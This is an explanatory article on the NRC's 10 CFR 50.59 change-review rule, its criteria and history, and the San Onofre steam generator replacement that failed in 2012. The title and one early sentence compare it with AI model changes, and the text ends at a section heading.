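# 10 CFR 50.59 and the San Onofre steam generators: when a change needs a new safety review, for reactors and for AI models

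## What a steam generator does and what a reactor license fixes

10 CFR 50.59 (title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part 50, section 59) is a regulation of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors. It allows the owner of a nuclear plant to make certain changes to the plant without asking the NRC first. Southern California Edison, the utility that ran the San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego, relied on the rule when it replaced the plant's steam generators in 2010 and 2011. A tube in one of the new generators leaked in January 2012. Neither of the plant's two working reactors ran again, and Edison retired both in June 2013.

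Public interest groups and members of Congress wanted to know how a utility could replace such large components without the NRC's prior approval. Developers of AI models now face a related problem, because they keep changing their models after release and someone has to decide which changes should require new safety testing. Nuclear plant owners have made such decisions for decades, in writing and subject to inspection.

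### Two water circuits and the tubes between them

San Onofre's reactors were pressurized water reactors, one of the two main types. Such a reactor has two separate water circuits. In the primary circuit, pumps push water through the reactor core, where it picks up heat and some radioactive material. High pressure keeps this water from boiling. It flows on to a steam generator, a vessel that can stand 70 feet tall and weigh 800 tons according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Steam Generator Tube Issues*, and there it passes through thousands of narrow metal tubes before it returns to the core. The water of the secondary circuit surrounds the tubes on the outside, at lower pressure. Heat crosses the tube walls, the outer water boils, and the steam turns a turbine that makes electricity. The steam then condenses and goes round again. (Boiling water reactors, the other type, make steam in the core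 itself and have no steam generators.)

A steam generator holds between 3,000 and 16,000 tubes, each about three-quarters of an inch across. Many narrow tubes offer far more surface for heat to cross than a few wide pipes would, and thin walls let heat through more easily than thick ones.

The same thin wall is also a safety barrier between water that has touched the reactor core and water that has not. Because the primary side is at higher pressure, any hole pushes radioactive water into the clean circuit. Such a leak is more serious than one of the same size elsewhere in the primary circuit because the steam pipes lead out of the reactor's containment building and operators can, in some situations, vent steam to the open air. The NRC wrote in an older fact sheet that if a tube bursts while the plant is running, radioactivity from the reactor's cooling water could escape directly to the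 atmosphere as steam. A worn tube therefore weakens one of the barriers between the fuel and the public, in addition to reducing the plant's electricity output somewhat.

Before the NRC lets a pressurized water reactor operate, the owner must show that radiation doses beyond the plant's fence would stay under federal limits even if a steam generator tube ruptured. Once the plant is running, the owner must inspect the tubes periodically, monitor the water for signs of leakage, and shut the reactor down quickly if a leak exceeds a set rate. Under the original limit at most plants, a tube must be repaired or taken out of service if less than 60 percent of its wall thickness remains. Owners usually plug such tubes. Plugging stops a tube from leaking, but it also stops hot water from flowing through it, so each plug slightly reduces the generator's heat-transfer surface.

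### Why owners replaced the first generators

The first generation of tubes aged badly. In the early to mid 1970s, all but one of the US pressurized water reactors had tubes of mill-annealed Alloy 600, a nickel-chromium-steel alloy that had not gone through a further heat treatment to resist corrosion. The chemistry of the surrounding water thinned the tube walls. Owners changed the chemistry, which nearly eliminated the thinning, but then the carbon steel plates that hold the tubes in position corroded. The corrosion products packed the gaps between plate and tube until they dented the tubes. Some tubes also cracked from a combination of stress and corrosion.

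Plants had to shut down more often for inspection. A few closed for good because of these troubles, and many others replaced the generators. The replacements had better materials. Heat-treated Alloy 600 came into use in the early 1980s, and most units built after 1989 used heat-treated Alloy 690, which contains more chromium and resists corrosion even better. Makers also switched to stainless steel for the support plates. According to a June 2024 NRC backgrounder, the heat-treated Alloy 690 tubes had not yet shown any stress corrosion cracking, and 73 percent of US pressurized water reactors used them. All of these changes were meant to reduce corrosion, but mechanical wear, metal rubbing on metal, damaged San Onofre's new tubes.

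Replacing a steam generator was thus routine by the time Edison did it, and so was doing it without prior NRC approval. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014) found that, since 1989, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under 50.59, while six replacements had followed a license amendment. These figures do not show whether 50.59 was the right route for Edison's design, because a replacement can be anything from a near copy to a substantially new machine.

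### What the license rests on

Under the traditional licensing route, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating license before it runs one. The NRC decides on both largely by reviewing what the applicant submits, so its permission applies to a particular plant as described, with particular analyses behind it. Judging whether a later change matters requires comparing it with that description, which consists mostly of three things.

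The safety analysis report is the longest of these documents. It describes how the plant is designed and operated, and it contains the analyses showing that the plant can withstand accidents, including a ruptured steam generator tube. NRC inspectors use it as a reference during construction and throughout operation. Because plants change, the owner must update the report periodically, which is why 50.59 refers to the "final safety analysis report (as updated)". If the report were out of date, the owner would be evaluating new changes against a description that no longer matched the plant.

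The design bases are narrower than the full safety analysis report. NRC regulations define them as the specific functions that a structure, system or component must perform and the values or ranges of values that bound its design. For a steam generator, the functions include moving heat out of the primary circuit and containing the primary water, and the bounding values include the pressures and temperatures that the tubes have to withstand. Much of the rest of the report describes details that an engineer could change without changing a design basis. The exact shape of a support and the way the tubes bend at the top of the bundle are examples, and such details can still matter a great deal.

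Technical specifications are operating limits that the NRC appends to the license. For steam generators, they cover how often and how extensively the owner must inspect the tubes, when a flawed tube must come out of service, what the owner must report, and how much leakage the plant may run with. Because they are part of the license, the owner needs a license amendment to make even a small change to them.

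The difference between the documents explains how an owner can make a large change without permission. Installing steam generators of a new design makes parts of the safety analysis report out of date, but it may leave the leakage limit in the technical specifications unchanged. Whether the owner needs permission then depends on how the change affects the analyses in the report, and the owner makes that assessment first.

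### How an owner amends a license

A license amendment is a change to the license that the NRC reviews and approves beforehand. To apply for one, the owner submits a technical case and its own analysis of whether the change involves a "significant hazards consideration", and sends a copy of the application to the state where the plant stands. 10 CFR 50.92 (eCFR, *Issuance of amendment*) sets three conditions for answering no. The change must not significantly raise the probability or consequences of a previously analyzed accident, create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety.

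The NRC's decision on whether a change involves a significant hazards consideration determines the timing of any hearing, not whether the change is safe. Under 10 CFR 50.91, which FindLaw reproduces, the NRC publishes its proposed decision in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, and normally allows 30 days for comment. People with a sufficient stake in the outcome may ask for a hearing. If the NRC finds a significant hazards consideration, it must offer the hearing before it acts. If it finds none, it can issue the amendment first and hold any hearing afterwards. Either way, as the NRC has explained, it may issue an amendment only if it concludes that there is reasonable assurance that the change will not endanger public health and safety. NRC staff record their conclusion in a written safety evaluation, which gives their reasons for approving or refusing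 the request.

If a license amendment for a job like a steam generator replacement involves a "material alteration" of the plant, the NRC issues a construction permit before the amendment. The agency may also skip the advance notice for a change without significant hazards if the plant would otherwise have to shut down or stay shut, unless it finds that the owner created the emergency by applying late.

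Edison eventually applied for a license amendment in April 2013, while it was trying to restart one of the reactors. The amendment would have capped that reactor at 70 percent power and changed the tube-integrity requirements in its technical specifications to match, according to the NRC's *SONGS Steam Generator Tube Degradation*. Edison had to request an amendment because it wanted to change the technical specifications.

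When owners have a choice, they have reasons to avoid the amendment process. The NRC bills for its review, at a professional rate of $337 an hour for fiscal 2026. The review also takes time, and the owner doesn't control its schedule, which is awkward when a huge custom-built component must be ordered years ahead and installed during a planned shutdown. An amendment also opens the project to challenge. Contested hearings often took years, according to the NRC, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). A new rule aims to shorten them. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), most license amendments will be on a track of roughly a year in proceedings that the agency announces from December 3, 2026.

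The fear of a long hearing is a somewhat weaker reason than it sounds. The NRC can put an amendment without significant hazards into effect while a hearing request is still pending, as it restates in each *Monthly Notice* of pending amendments. An owner confident that its new generators were close to the old ones had less to fear from opponents than from the staff's questions, which might take a long time to answer and might lead to a different design. For the public, those questions are the reason to have the process. NRC officials have disagreed about whether they would have exposed the flaw at San Onofre.

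### Who was involved, and when

Edison held the operating license, so it had to judge the change under 50.59 and answer to the NRC for the adequacy of the design. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a Japanese engineering company, designed and built the four replacement generators, two for each reactor. The NRC's Region IV office in Arlington, Texas, did the day-to-day oversight, while specialists at the agency's headquarters handled license amendments.

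California had a limited role in safety decisions because federal law reserves radiological safety at nuclear plants to the NRC. The NRC consults a state about a license amendment, but the state can't veto the decision or require a delay. California had more influence over costs. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the rates Edison charges its customers, had a say in who would pay for the new generators and, later, for the closed plant.

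The dates here come from *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, by three senior NRC managers (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). Edison replaced the steam generators of Unit 2 in January 2010 and those of Unit 3 in January 2011. On January 31, 2012, one of Unit 3's generators began to leak from the primary to the secondary side, and operators shut the reactor down. Unit 2 was already shut down for refueling. Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit, but on June 7, 2013, it announced that it would retire both units.

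### The question for a change rule

Owners of operating plants regularly swap pumps, revise procedures, update calculations and replace parts that nobody makes any more. In 2014 the NRC Office of the Inspector General put the number of 50.59 reviews by American owners at about 49,000 a year. The NRC could not take each of those through public notice and a staff safety evaluation, and most would not be worth the effort. But if owners could change whatever they liked, the safety analysis that the NRC approved would soon no longer match the plant. The owner is the obvious party to decide which changes need approval because it knows the plant best, but an awkward one because it has the most to gain from finding that no approval is needed.

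A rule like 10 CFR 50.59 has to settle which changes a reactor's owner may judge alone. The NRC has changed which ones qualify before and may do so again. In July 2026 it proposed letting owners make some changes to their calculation methods that now need its review, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

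## Deciding whether a plant change needs prior approval

A plant owner should first determine through ordinary engineering that a change is safe and effective, and then apply 50.59 to find out whether it needs a license amendment before going ahead. *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), published by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the trade association of the American nuclear industry, describes this order. NEI calls the rule a threshold for regulatory review, "not the final determination of safety". The duty to get the design right comes from Appendix B to the same part of the regulations, which covers design control and applies for as long as the plant operates.

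A change can therefore be reviewed correctly and still be badly designed. The reviewer relies on the engineers' account of the new component, so if that account is wrong, the review's conclusions may be wrong too.

Most owners base their reviews on NEI's guide, NEI 96-07. NEI revised the February 2000 draft once more, and in November the NRC endorsed the result in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2000), which it numbered Regulatory Guide 1.187. Owners may use other methods if the NRC accepts them. The NRC also warned that NEI's worked examples might not fit every plant, and it corrected parts of the guidance after San Onofre.

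### Which changes fall under the rule

The current rule (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) covers changes to the plant and its procedures as described in the safety analysis report, along with tests and experiments that the report does not describe. An engineer has to rule out several other routes before going further.

If a plant change requires new wording in the technical specifications, the owner needs a license amendment for that part but may be able to make the rest of the change without one. In an example from NEI, a modification adds components, reroutes piping and alters the settings at which the reactor's protection system acts. The NRC must approve the new settings because they are in the technical specifications, while the owner evaluates the new components and piping under 50.59.

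Separate rules cover maintenance and some kinds of change, including changes to security plans, emergency plans and quality assurance programs. According to the NRC's guidance for its inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), work is probably maintenance if the plant returns to the same configuration afterwards. For example, replacing a worn pump with an identical one is maintenance, but replacing it with one of a different design is a change. A temporary alteration made for maintenance also needs a 50.59 review if the owner expects it to stay in place for more than 90 days with the reactor at power.

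NEI's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (1999), an earlier draft of the industry guide, came with NRC staff comments and NEI's replies. The staff objected that an owner might treat a new type of reactor fuel as "maintenance" on the core, or extra electrical loads as maintenance on a safety power supply. NEI agreed that neither would qualify. A new steam generator with tubes of a better alloy is not an identical replacement either, so it comes under 50.59.

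### Screening

Screening determines whether the change needs a written evaluation. Under the rule, a "change" is a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant will perform it. NEI defines a design function as one that the safety analyses rely on, or one that supports or affects such a function. One design function of a steam generator tube is to contain the reactor's cooling water.

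A change that improves the design functions or doesn't affect them "screens out", meaning the owner can make it with no further 50.59 work. A commenter later argued that every modification to equipment needed for a design function should get an evaluation. The NRC staff disagreed, saying that only adverse changes could meet any of the rule's criteria.

NEI's examples show how fine the distinctions can be:

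- An owner wants to fit a different kind of relay in the circuit that stops an emergency diesel generator from running too fast. The safety analysis report does not mention the relay, but it does describe the generator. The engineer has to ask whether the new relay would affect the generator or the trip circuit. If it would not, the change screens out.
- Certain valves must stay open so that emergency water can reach the reactor. Replacing the motor unit that moves such a valve screens out if the new one does the same job. Keeping the valve closed and relying on it to open automatically needs an evaluation, because it makes the emergency supply less reliable.
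- Operators move from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, so they make their mid-shift rounds every six hours instead of every four. The safety analysis report assumes that a broken steam or water pipe goes unnoticed for at most four hours. A staffing decision therefore affects an accident analysis, and the owner has to evaluate it.

The shift example is the most useful because nobody touched any equipment. The NRC warned its inspectors that an engineer who only searched the safety analysis report for the name of the altered part could miss such indirect effects. The NRC also said that a change needs an evaluation if the owner cannot conclude that it has no adverse effect.

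Owners also have to decide how to divide large projects for review. If an owner judged only the net result, improvements in some parts of a redesigned component could hide the ways in which it is worse. The NRC told inspectors that an owner should review each change separately unless the changes depend on one another and cannot be separated for functional reasons. A gain under one criterion cannot make up for a loss under another. NEI's draft was somewhat looser because it also allowed an owner to evaluate changes together if it made them collectively to address one design or operational issue. For a component that differs from its predecessor in as many ways as a new steam generator, that wording leaves a good deal to the owner's judgment.

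### The eight criteria

A change that does not screen out goes to a written evaluation. The owner must obtain a license amendment first if the change would do any one of these things:

- (i) raise by more than a minimal amount the frequency of an accident that the safety analysis report already evaluates;
- (ii) raise by more than a minimal amount the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
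- (iii) raise by more than a minimal amount the consequences of an accident that the report already evaluates;
- (iv) raise by more than a minimal amount the consequences of such an equipment malfunction;
- (v) make possible a type of accident that the report does not evaluate;
- (vi) make possible a malfunction with a result that the report does not evaluate;
- (vii) exceed or alter a design basis limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
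- (viii) depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses in its safety analyses or to establish the design bases.

Criteria (i) to (vii) apply to changes in the plant, its procedures and its tests, and criterion (viii) applies to changes in the calculations. "Consequences" means only radiation dose, so an accident that ruins the plant financially but releases no radioactive material has no consequences for this purpose.

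The NRC intended criterion (v) to cover only conditions that the plant's designers would have had to plan for if the possibility had existed from the start. An accident that could happen only after several independent failures does not count as a new type.

Criterion (vi) concerns the result of a malfunction, whatever its cause. Suppose an owner replaces an analog control system for the water supply to the steam generators with a digital one, which can fail in new ways. NEI wrote that this does not meet the criterion if the safety analysis report already covers the outcome, such as the water flow going to its maximum or minimum. The owner must still consider under criterion (ii) whether the new way of failing makes a malfunction more likely. The same reasoning applies to a steam generator. A tube that fails through some unforeseen mechanism leaves a hole much like one left by corrosion, and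 the safety analysis report already analyzes a ruptured tube. A new cause of failure can therefore fall outside (vi) if its effect has already been analyzed, and the owner has to account for it when estimating likelihood.

Criterion (vii) has no allowance for a minimal change. The barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the reactor's cooling system (which includes the steam generator tubes) and the containment building. The limits are values such as the pressure the cooling system can withstand. NEI and the NRC staff disagreed about which quantities count as limits. NEI counted only those that directly determine whether a barrier holds, and the staff thought this test too narrow and rather subjective. NEI dropped one sentence but kept the test. For example, it treats the gas pressure inside a fuel rod as a limit, but not how long the fuel stays in the reactor, although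 that time helps determine the pressure.

The evaluation must include the reasons for its conclusions. The NRC expects enough detail for an independent reviewer to follow the reasoning without consulting the author, and it does not accept a checklist. The evaluation should cover which systems the change affects, which accident analyses use the affected values, and what would happen if the changed equipment failed. It may be brief if the change has little significance.

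### Changing the calculation instead of the plant

The result of a safety analysis depends on the method as well as the plant, so an owner could make a worse component look acceptable by switching to a more favorable method. Criterion (viii) exists to prevent that. The rule defines two kinds of departure from a method.

An owner departs from a method if it changes any element of it, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". Replacing the method with another is also a departure, unless the NRC has approved the new method for the intended application. An owner that switches to an approved method has to use all of it, including the conditions the NRC attached, not just the parts that help.

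A revised calculation is "conservative" if its result is closer to the design limit, the opposite of what most readers would expect. In NEI's example, a containment building has a design limit of 50 pounds per square inch, and the existing analysis predicts a peak pressure of 45 in an accident. If a revised calculation predicts 48, it is conservative and the owner may adopt it without approval, but if it predicts 40, the owner needs approval. The lower prediction would increase the apparent room for later changes from five pounds per square inch to ten, even though the building had not changed.

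Results are "essentially the same" if they differ by no more than the margin of error for that type of analysis. In NEI's example, engineers move a program from a mainframe to a workstation, and the results differ by less than 1 percent. The NRC added the condition that the owner may not rely on the small difference to show that it meets a limit.

Criterion (viii) does not usually apply to the inputs to a calculation, such as flow rates, temperatures and dimensions. The owner judges a change in an input as a change to the plant, unless the input is part of the method. NEI describes an owner that analyzed a pipe break with the reactor at 105 percent of normal power and later wants to repeat the analysis at 100 percent. Normally the new power level is only a new input. But if the NRC accepted the original analysis because the extra 5 percent made up for assumptions the agency found too optimistic,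 the 105 percent is an element of the method, and removing it calls for an evaluation under criterion (viii).

The criterion also covers only methods that the safety analysis report describes and uses for its safety analyses or design bases. It does not cover a manufacturer's design program that the report never mentions, even if much of a component's design depends on it. An early NEI draft would have exempted methods that the report merely cited. The NRC staff objected that these reports rarely describe their methods in full, and NEI changed the text so that the rule covers any method the report names as the one used for a particular analysis.

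### How much is "more than minimal"

Four of the eight criteria allow a minimal increase, and the guidance gives numbers for each.

NEI accepts a calculated increase in accident frequency of up to 10 percent over the frequency before the change. It also accepts any increase that leaves the frequency below one in a million per year, or below a threshold specific to the plant. An accident expected once in 100 million years could therefore become nearly a hundred times more frequent without approval, which is defensible because it would still be extremely unlikely. NEI also sorts accidents into broad classes, from those that a plant might see every year to those that nobody expects in its lifetime. A change that moves an accident into a more frequent class always counts as a more than minimal increase.

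For malfunctions of equipment, NEI proposed a factor of two, so that a part could become up to twice as likely to fail. The NRC staff considered this reasonable for a single component but wanted to know where it applied. For example, if an owner alters a circuit breaker that serves an emergency generator, the factor could apply to the failure rate of the breaker, the generator, or the plant's whole emergency power supply. NEI answered that the factor applies to the component if the change affects one component, and to a complete train of equipment if the change affects the duplicate trains of a system. The staff also asked for the rationale behind the number, but NEI gave none in its written reply.

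These numbers apply only when somebody calculates a frequency, and usually nobody does. NEI expects most owners to rely on engineering judgment and on whether the new part meets the applicable codes. Meeting a code may not be enough, however. The NRC staff pointed out that the main American code for pressure equipment protects a pump's casing against bursting, but the pump may jam at a lower stress than the code allows. NEI added other design limits to its wording. The staff also noted that the reliability of digital equipment is extremely hard to quantify or even estimate, which makes a factor of two difficult to apply to software.

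NEI's guidance counts an increase in frequency or likelihood only if it is "discernable and attributable" to the change. If the uncertainties are so large that nobody can reasonably conclude that the frequency has changed, the effect counts as negligible. Doubt can therefore let a change through the evaluation, whereas at screening it sends the change on to an evaluation. This is reasonable because no engineer can prove that a new part will never fail more often than the old one, and a stricter standard would send almost everything to the NRC. But the standard gives the least protection where knowledge is poorest, since a familiar part with a known weakness shows a discernible increase and an unfamiliar design with an unknown weakness does not.

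The dose test is more exact. The NRC considers an increase minimal if it is no more than 10 percent of the difference between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and if the new dose stays within the value given for that kind of accident in the Standard Review Plan, the NRC staff's manual for judging license applications. A change of around 0.1 rem needs no approval even if it fails these tests. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, equal to 1,000 millirem.) NEI (2011), a draft guidance document for new plants, repeated the 10 percent test and the Standard Review Plan limit.

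Suppose a plant's safety analysis report predicts a dose of 5 rem for some accident and the limit is 25 rem, leaving a margin of 20 rem. One change may use a tenth of that margin, or 2 rem, which raises the predicted dose to 7 rem. The next change starts from 7 rem, because the rule treats the report as including every change made since its last update. That change may use a tenth of the remaining 18 rem, which raises the predicted dose to 8.8 rem. If every change uses a full tenth, the share of the original margin left after *n* changes is 0.9 to the power *n*.

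| Changes made, each using a tenth of the margin | Share of original margin left | Margin left (rem) | Predicted dose (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 90% | 18.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 81% | 16.2 | 8.8 |
| 7 | 48% | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 35% | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| 22 | 10% | 2.0 | 23.0 |

Seven changes, each minimal, use up just over half of the margin and triple the predicted dose. Further minimal changes would never quite bring the dose to the limit. In practice, the Standard Review Plan would often limit the increases much earlier. If its value for this accident were 6 rem, the first change could raise the dose only to 6 rem, and any later increase of more than about 0.1 rem would need approval. The table therefore shows the worst case, in which the plan's value is no lower than the legal limit and every change uses its full allowance.

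The other two allowances have no similar limit. Eight successive 10 percent increases would more than double an accident's frequency, and three successive doublings would make a part eight times as likely to fail. The classes of accident frequency put some limit on the first kind of increase, but an owner has to notice the trend in the second.

### Where the allowance came from

The rule did not always allow minimal increases. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued 50.59 in 1962 so that owners could make certain changes without approval, and it revised some of the criteria in 1968. The revised rule required approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". A change involved one if the probability or consequences of an already evaluated accident or malfunction "may be increased", if it might create a different type of accident or malfunction, or if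 it reduced a margin of safety defined in the basis for a technical specification.

Read literally, "may be increased" covers any increase, however small, and even the possibility of one. Owners read it less strictly, and many built their programs on NSAC-125, a guide the industry issued in 1989. The NRC staff (1997) thought the guide's process generally sound but could not endorse it, partly because they considered its advice on increases in probability or consequences more lenient than the wording of the rule. According to NEI, the disagreement became clear in 1996, the year it reissued NSAC-125 with minor changes as the first version of NEI 96-07.

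The NRC could either hold owners to the rule's text or change the text. In March 1998 the commissioners told the staff to change it so that owners could make changes involving only minimal increases without prior approval. The NRC proposed a new rule that October. After public comment, Travers (1999), the agency's chief staff officer, recommended final wording to the commissioners in *Plans for Final Rule*. The NRC published the new rule on October 4, 1999.

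The industry's case was mostly about wasted effort. NEI said that owners had prepared amendment requests, and the NRC had reviewed them, for many changes with little or no effect on the plant, and that some owners had dropped beneficial changes on learning that they would need an amendment. NEI also argued that minimal increases did not undermine the original license. The designers had sorted accidents only into broad classes of frequency, so a slight rise within a class did not change any conclusion the NRC had relied on. This second argument is persuasive for a single change but less so for a long series, as the arithmetic shows.

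Some commenters thought rewriting the rule was unnecessary and wanted the NRC to endorse NEI's guide under the old wording. That would have left the guide in conflict with the rule's text. Others objected to putting definitions in the rule. One thought they would add confusion, and another pointed out that the NRC would need a new rulemaking each time it wanted to change its interpretation. The NRC kept the definitions for clarity.

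The debate over the rule was fairly one-sided. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that published the final rule, lists 60 commenters. Thirty-five were utilities with power reactors, six were individuals, and none was listed as a public interest group. Forty of the 60 endorsed NEI's comments.

The rewrite split the old compound criteria into separate ones and replaced the criterion on margins of safety with criteria on barrier limits and calculation methods. It also dropped the phrase "unreviewed safety question", which the NRC said had led people to confuse whether a change was safe with whether it needed approval. A change that met one of the old criteria, and so needed approval, might still be safe. The more dangerous confusion is to treat an owner's finding that a change needs no approval as a finding that the change is safe.

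### How often owners use the rule, and what the NRC sees

In 2014 the NRC's Inspector General estimated that each reactor averaged about 475 screenings and five full evaluations a year. That is roughly one evaluation for every 95 screenings, so most decisions under 50.59 end at screening, the step with the least paperwork.

At least every 24 months, the owner must send the NRC a brief description of the changes it made under the rule, with a summary of each evaluation. The NRC confirmed that this report does not cover changes that screened out. At the average rate, a report covering one reactor for two years would summarize about ten evaluations, while the records of about 950 screenings would stay at the plant. Owners must keep records of plant changes until the license ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years. The requirement to document screenings comes from the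 owners' quality assurance programs, not from the rule itself.

The proportions may be reasonable, since most changes at a plant are small and NRC inspectors can ask to see the screening records. But the routine reports the NRC receives cover only changes that owners have already recognized as potentially adverse, so a change that an owner wrongly screens out won't appear in the report that might have drawn attention to it.

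The size of a project does not decide the route either, as the many steam generator replacements made under 50.59 show.

### The rule today

The 1999 criteria are still in force. The eCFR text of 50.59, current to July 9, 2026, shows amendments in July and December 2024 and none since. In July 2026, the NRC proposed loosening criterion (viii), the only one of the eight that concerns calculation methods.

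50.59 applies to plants with operating licenses under Part 50 or combined licenses under Part 52. It does not cover plants licensed under Part 53, the NRC's newer framework for reactor licensing, so Part 53 needs its own change rule. Part 53 relies more heavily on numerical estimates of how often accidents would happen and how bad they would be. In 1999 a few commenters suggested moving 50.59 in that direction, but the NRC deferred the idea to later work. Such estimates remain optional under 50.59, and an owner without one has only engineering judgment for deciding whether an increase is more than minimal. When a plant's license already rests on such estimates, the owner can compare each change with an existing estimate, which makes a small increase easier to see if the model behind the estimate represents the part that is changing.

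## How San Onofre's new steam generators went through the review

Edison decided to replace the steam generators under 50.59 years before it completed the review. It formed a team in late 2001 to study replacing the generators of Units 2 and 3, and it gave Mitsubishi the contract in September 2004. The existing generators were degrading, and Edison expected them to last only several more years, although both reactors had licenses until 2022. In December 2005, the California Public Utilities Commission approved the project, which was expected to cost about $680 million. On June 7, 2006, Edison told the NRC that it intended to make the replacement under 50.59. Most of these dates come from the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), which also describes the review that Edison completed in September 2009.

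### What changed inside the generators

In its 2006 briefing for the NRC, Edison said that the replacement would not include an increase in reactor power. It listed the main improvements as a larger heat-transfer surface, tubes of heat-treated Alloy 690, better-designed anti-vibration bars (the metal strips that steady the tubes at the top of the bundle), an integral steam nozzle, better material for the tube supports, and a forged shell. The tube and support details in the table below come from the NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), the report of the team that inspected the plant after the leak.

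| Feature | Original generators (Combustion Engineering) | Replacements (Mitsubishi) |
|---|---|---|
| Height and upper diameter | 65.5 feet, 22 feet | The same |
| Weight | 620 tons | 643.6 tons |
| Number of tubes | 9,350 | 9,727 |
| Tube material | Mill-annealed Alloy 600 | Heat-treated Alloy 690 |
| Tube outside diameter | 0.750 inch | 0.750 inch |
| Tube wall thickness | 0.048 inch | 0.043 inch |
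| Shape at the top | U-bends and square bends | U-bends only |
| Supports along the tubes | Carbon steel lattices ("eggcrates") | Seven stainless steel plates with three-lobed holes |
| Supports at the top | Carbon steel diagonal bars ("batwings") and vertical straps | Six sets of V-shaped stainless steel bars |
| Support under the tubesheet | Central stay cylinder | None, but a thicker tubesheet |

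Each new steam generator has 377 more tubes than the original, an increase of 4 percent, in a vessel of the same height and upper diameter. The tube walls are about a tenth thinner.

Most of the changes addressed known faults of older generators, especially corrosion of the tubes and support plates. The holes in the new plates touch each tube at fewer points and leave more room for water to pass, so less debris collects in them. The NRC described such design changes as common in replacement generators.

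The largest structural change was the removal of the stay cylinder. It had stood beneath the tubesheet, the thick plate that holds the ends of the tubes, and helped to carry the load on it. A tubesheet about 28 inches thick was rigid enough without the cylinder. In other generators of the original type, steam and water crossed the tubes quickly in the central region, and the batwings wore the tubes there. According to the NRC, the designers removed the cylinder partly to eliminate this fast flow and reduce the wear. Gundersen (2012), in *San Onofre's Steam Generator Failures Could Have Been Prevented*, a report for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, wrote that they removed it to make room for the extra tubes, and both reasons may be true.

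The new anti-vibration bars are also supported differently. The tube bundle supports them, and they are not attached to the wrapper, the shell around the bundle. How well they restrain the tubes therefore depends on the contact between the tubes and the bars.

### A replacement "in kind"

Engineers from Edison and Mitsubishi described the project in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* in January 2012, the month of the leak. In the passages Gundersen quotes, the project's "major premise" was that Edison would carry it out under 50.59, without prior NRC approval. For that, the new generators had to be an "in-kind" replacement for the old ones "in terms of form, fit and function", meaning they would occupy the same space and do the same job. This description is fair but covers little of the inside of the vessel.

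The purchasing documents are further evidence that Edison set this goal early. Friends of the Earth quoted them in its comments on a draft of the NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, the agency's July 2015 ruling on the group's petition about San Onofre. Edison had asked bidders for generators that would need no license amendment and wanted the supplier to "guarantee in writing that the [replacement steam generator] design is licensable." A design specification also required the supplier to provide an engineering evaluation justifying the replacement under 50.59.

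That last requirement is the most troubling because it made the supplier justify a conclusion the customer had already specified. An engineer given that task has a reason to look for arguments that support the conclusion. But nothing in the quoted passages shows that anyone altered a calculation to fit it.

*Review of Tube Wear Identified in the San Onofre Replacement Steam Generators* (Large, 2013), written for Friends of the Earth, examines Mitsubishi's root cause report. One passage in that report discusses design changes that might have made 50.59 harder to satisfy. It raises the possibility that the wish to avoid an amendment discouraged a change that would have protected the tubes, which is more serious than what the purchasing documents suggest. Showing that this happened would require knowing which changes the designers considered, whether they would have worked, and how much 50.59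 mattered compared with the other reasons for leaving them out.

Gundersen made a broader charge, that Edison had escaped a more thorough review by presenting the generators as like-for-like. He compared eight design changes with the eight criteria and counted 39 "separate safety issues", any one of which he argued should have led to an amendment. Each of the 39 pairs one change with one criterion, so the removal of the stay cylinder counts eight times. Some also depend on hindsight. For example, he finds a higher accident frequency partly because the project had already been proven to increase tube failures, which Edison could not have known in 2009.

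He also wrote that Edison told the NRC in June 2006 that Mitsubishi would build to the same design specifications as the originals. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the briefing that month disclosed the extra tubes, the added weight, the new alloy and the new bars. The inspector general's list of key improvements from the briefing does not include the removal of the stay cylinder. The NRC's Office of Investigations later looked into whether an Edison employee had willfully given inspectors incomplete or inaccurate information about the replacement, and closed the case in May 2014 without substantiating the allegation.

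The 50.59 test is whether a change has adverse effects, not whether it is "like-for-like," so even a close copy can fail because of one bad feature.

The NRC saw nothing wrong with designing a change to fit the rule. Its staff reasoned that any change meeting the criteria does not raise the risk by more than a minimal amount, affect the barrier limits or depart from an accepted method. NEI's guide also expressly allows an owner to redesign a change so that it can proceed without approval, and NRC inspectors may examine the change either way. This reasoning is good for most changes, because an owner that redesigns to stay within the criteria will usually end up closer to the plant that the NRC originally reviewed, which is one purpose of the rule. It is weaker when the owner is mistaken about what the change will do, because the design then meets the criteria only according to the owner's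 calculations.

Edison replied to the group's comments in a letter of April 3, 2015. The NRC called Edison's points direct rebuttals and did not change the ruling because of them. Edison's formal position was that, as its review had concluded, the rule did not require an amendment for the installation. The American Nuclear Society's news piece *San Onofre debate now more public* also defended the process. It said that the NRC dictates what an owner may change and when it must seek an amendment, and that San Onofre had followed this process fully.

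### The package of September 2009

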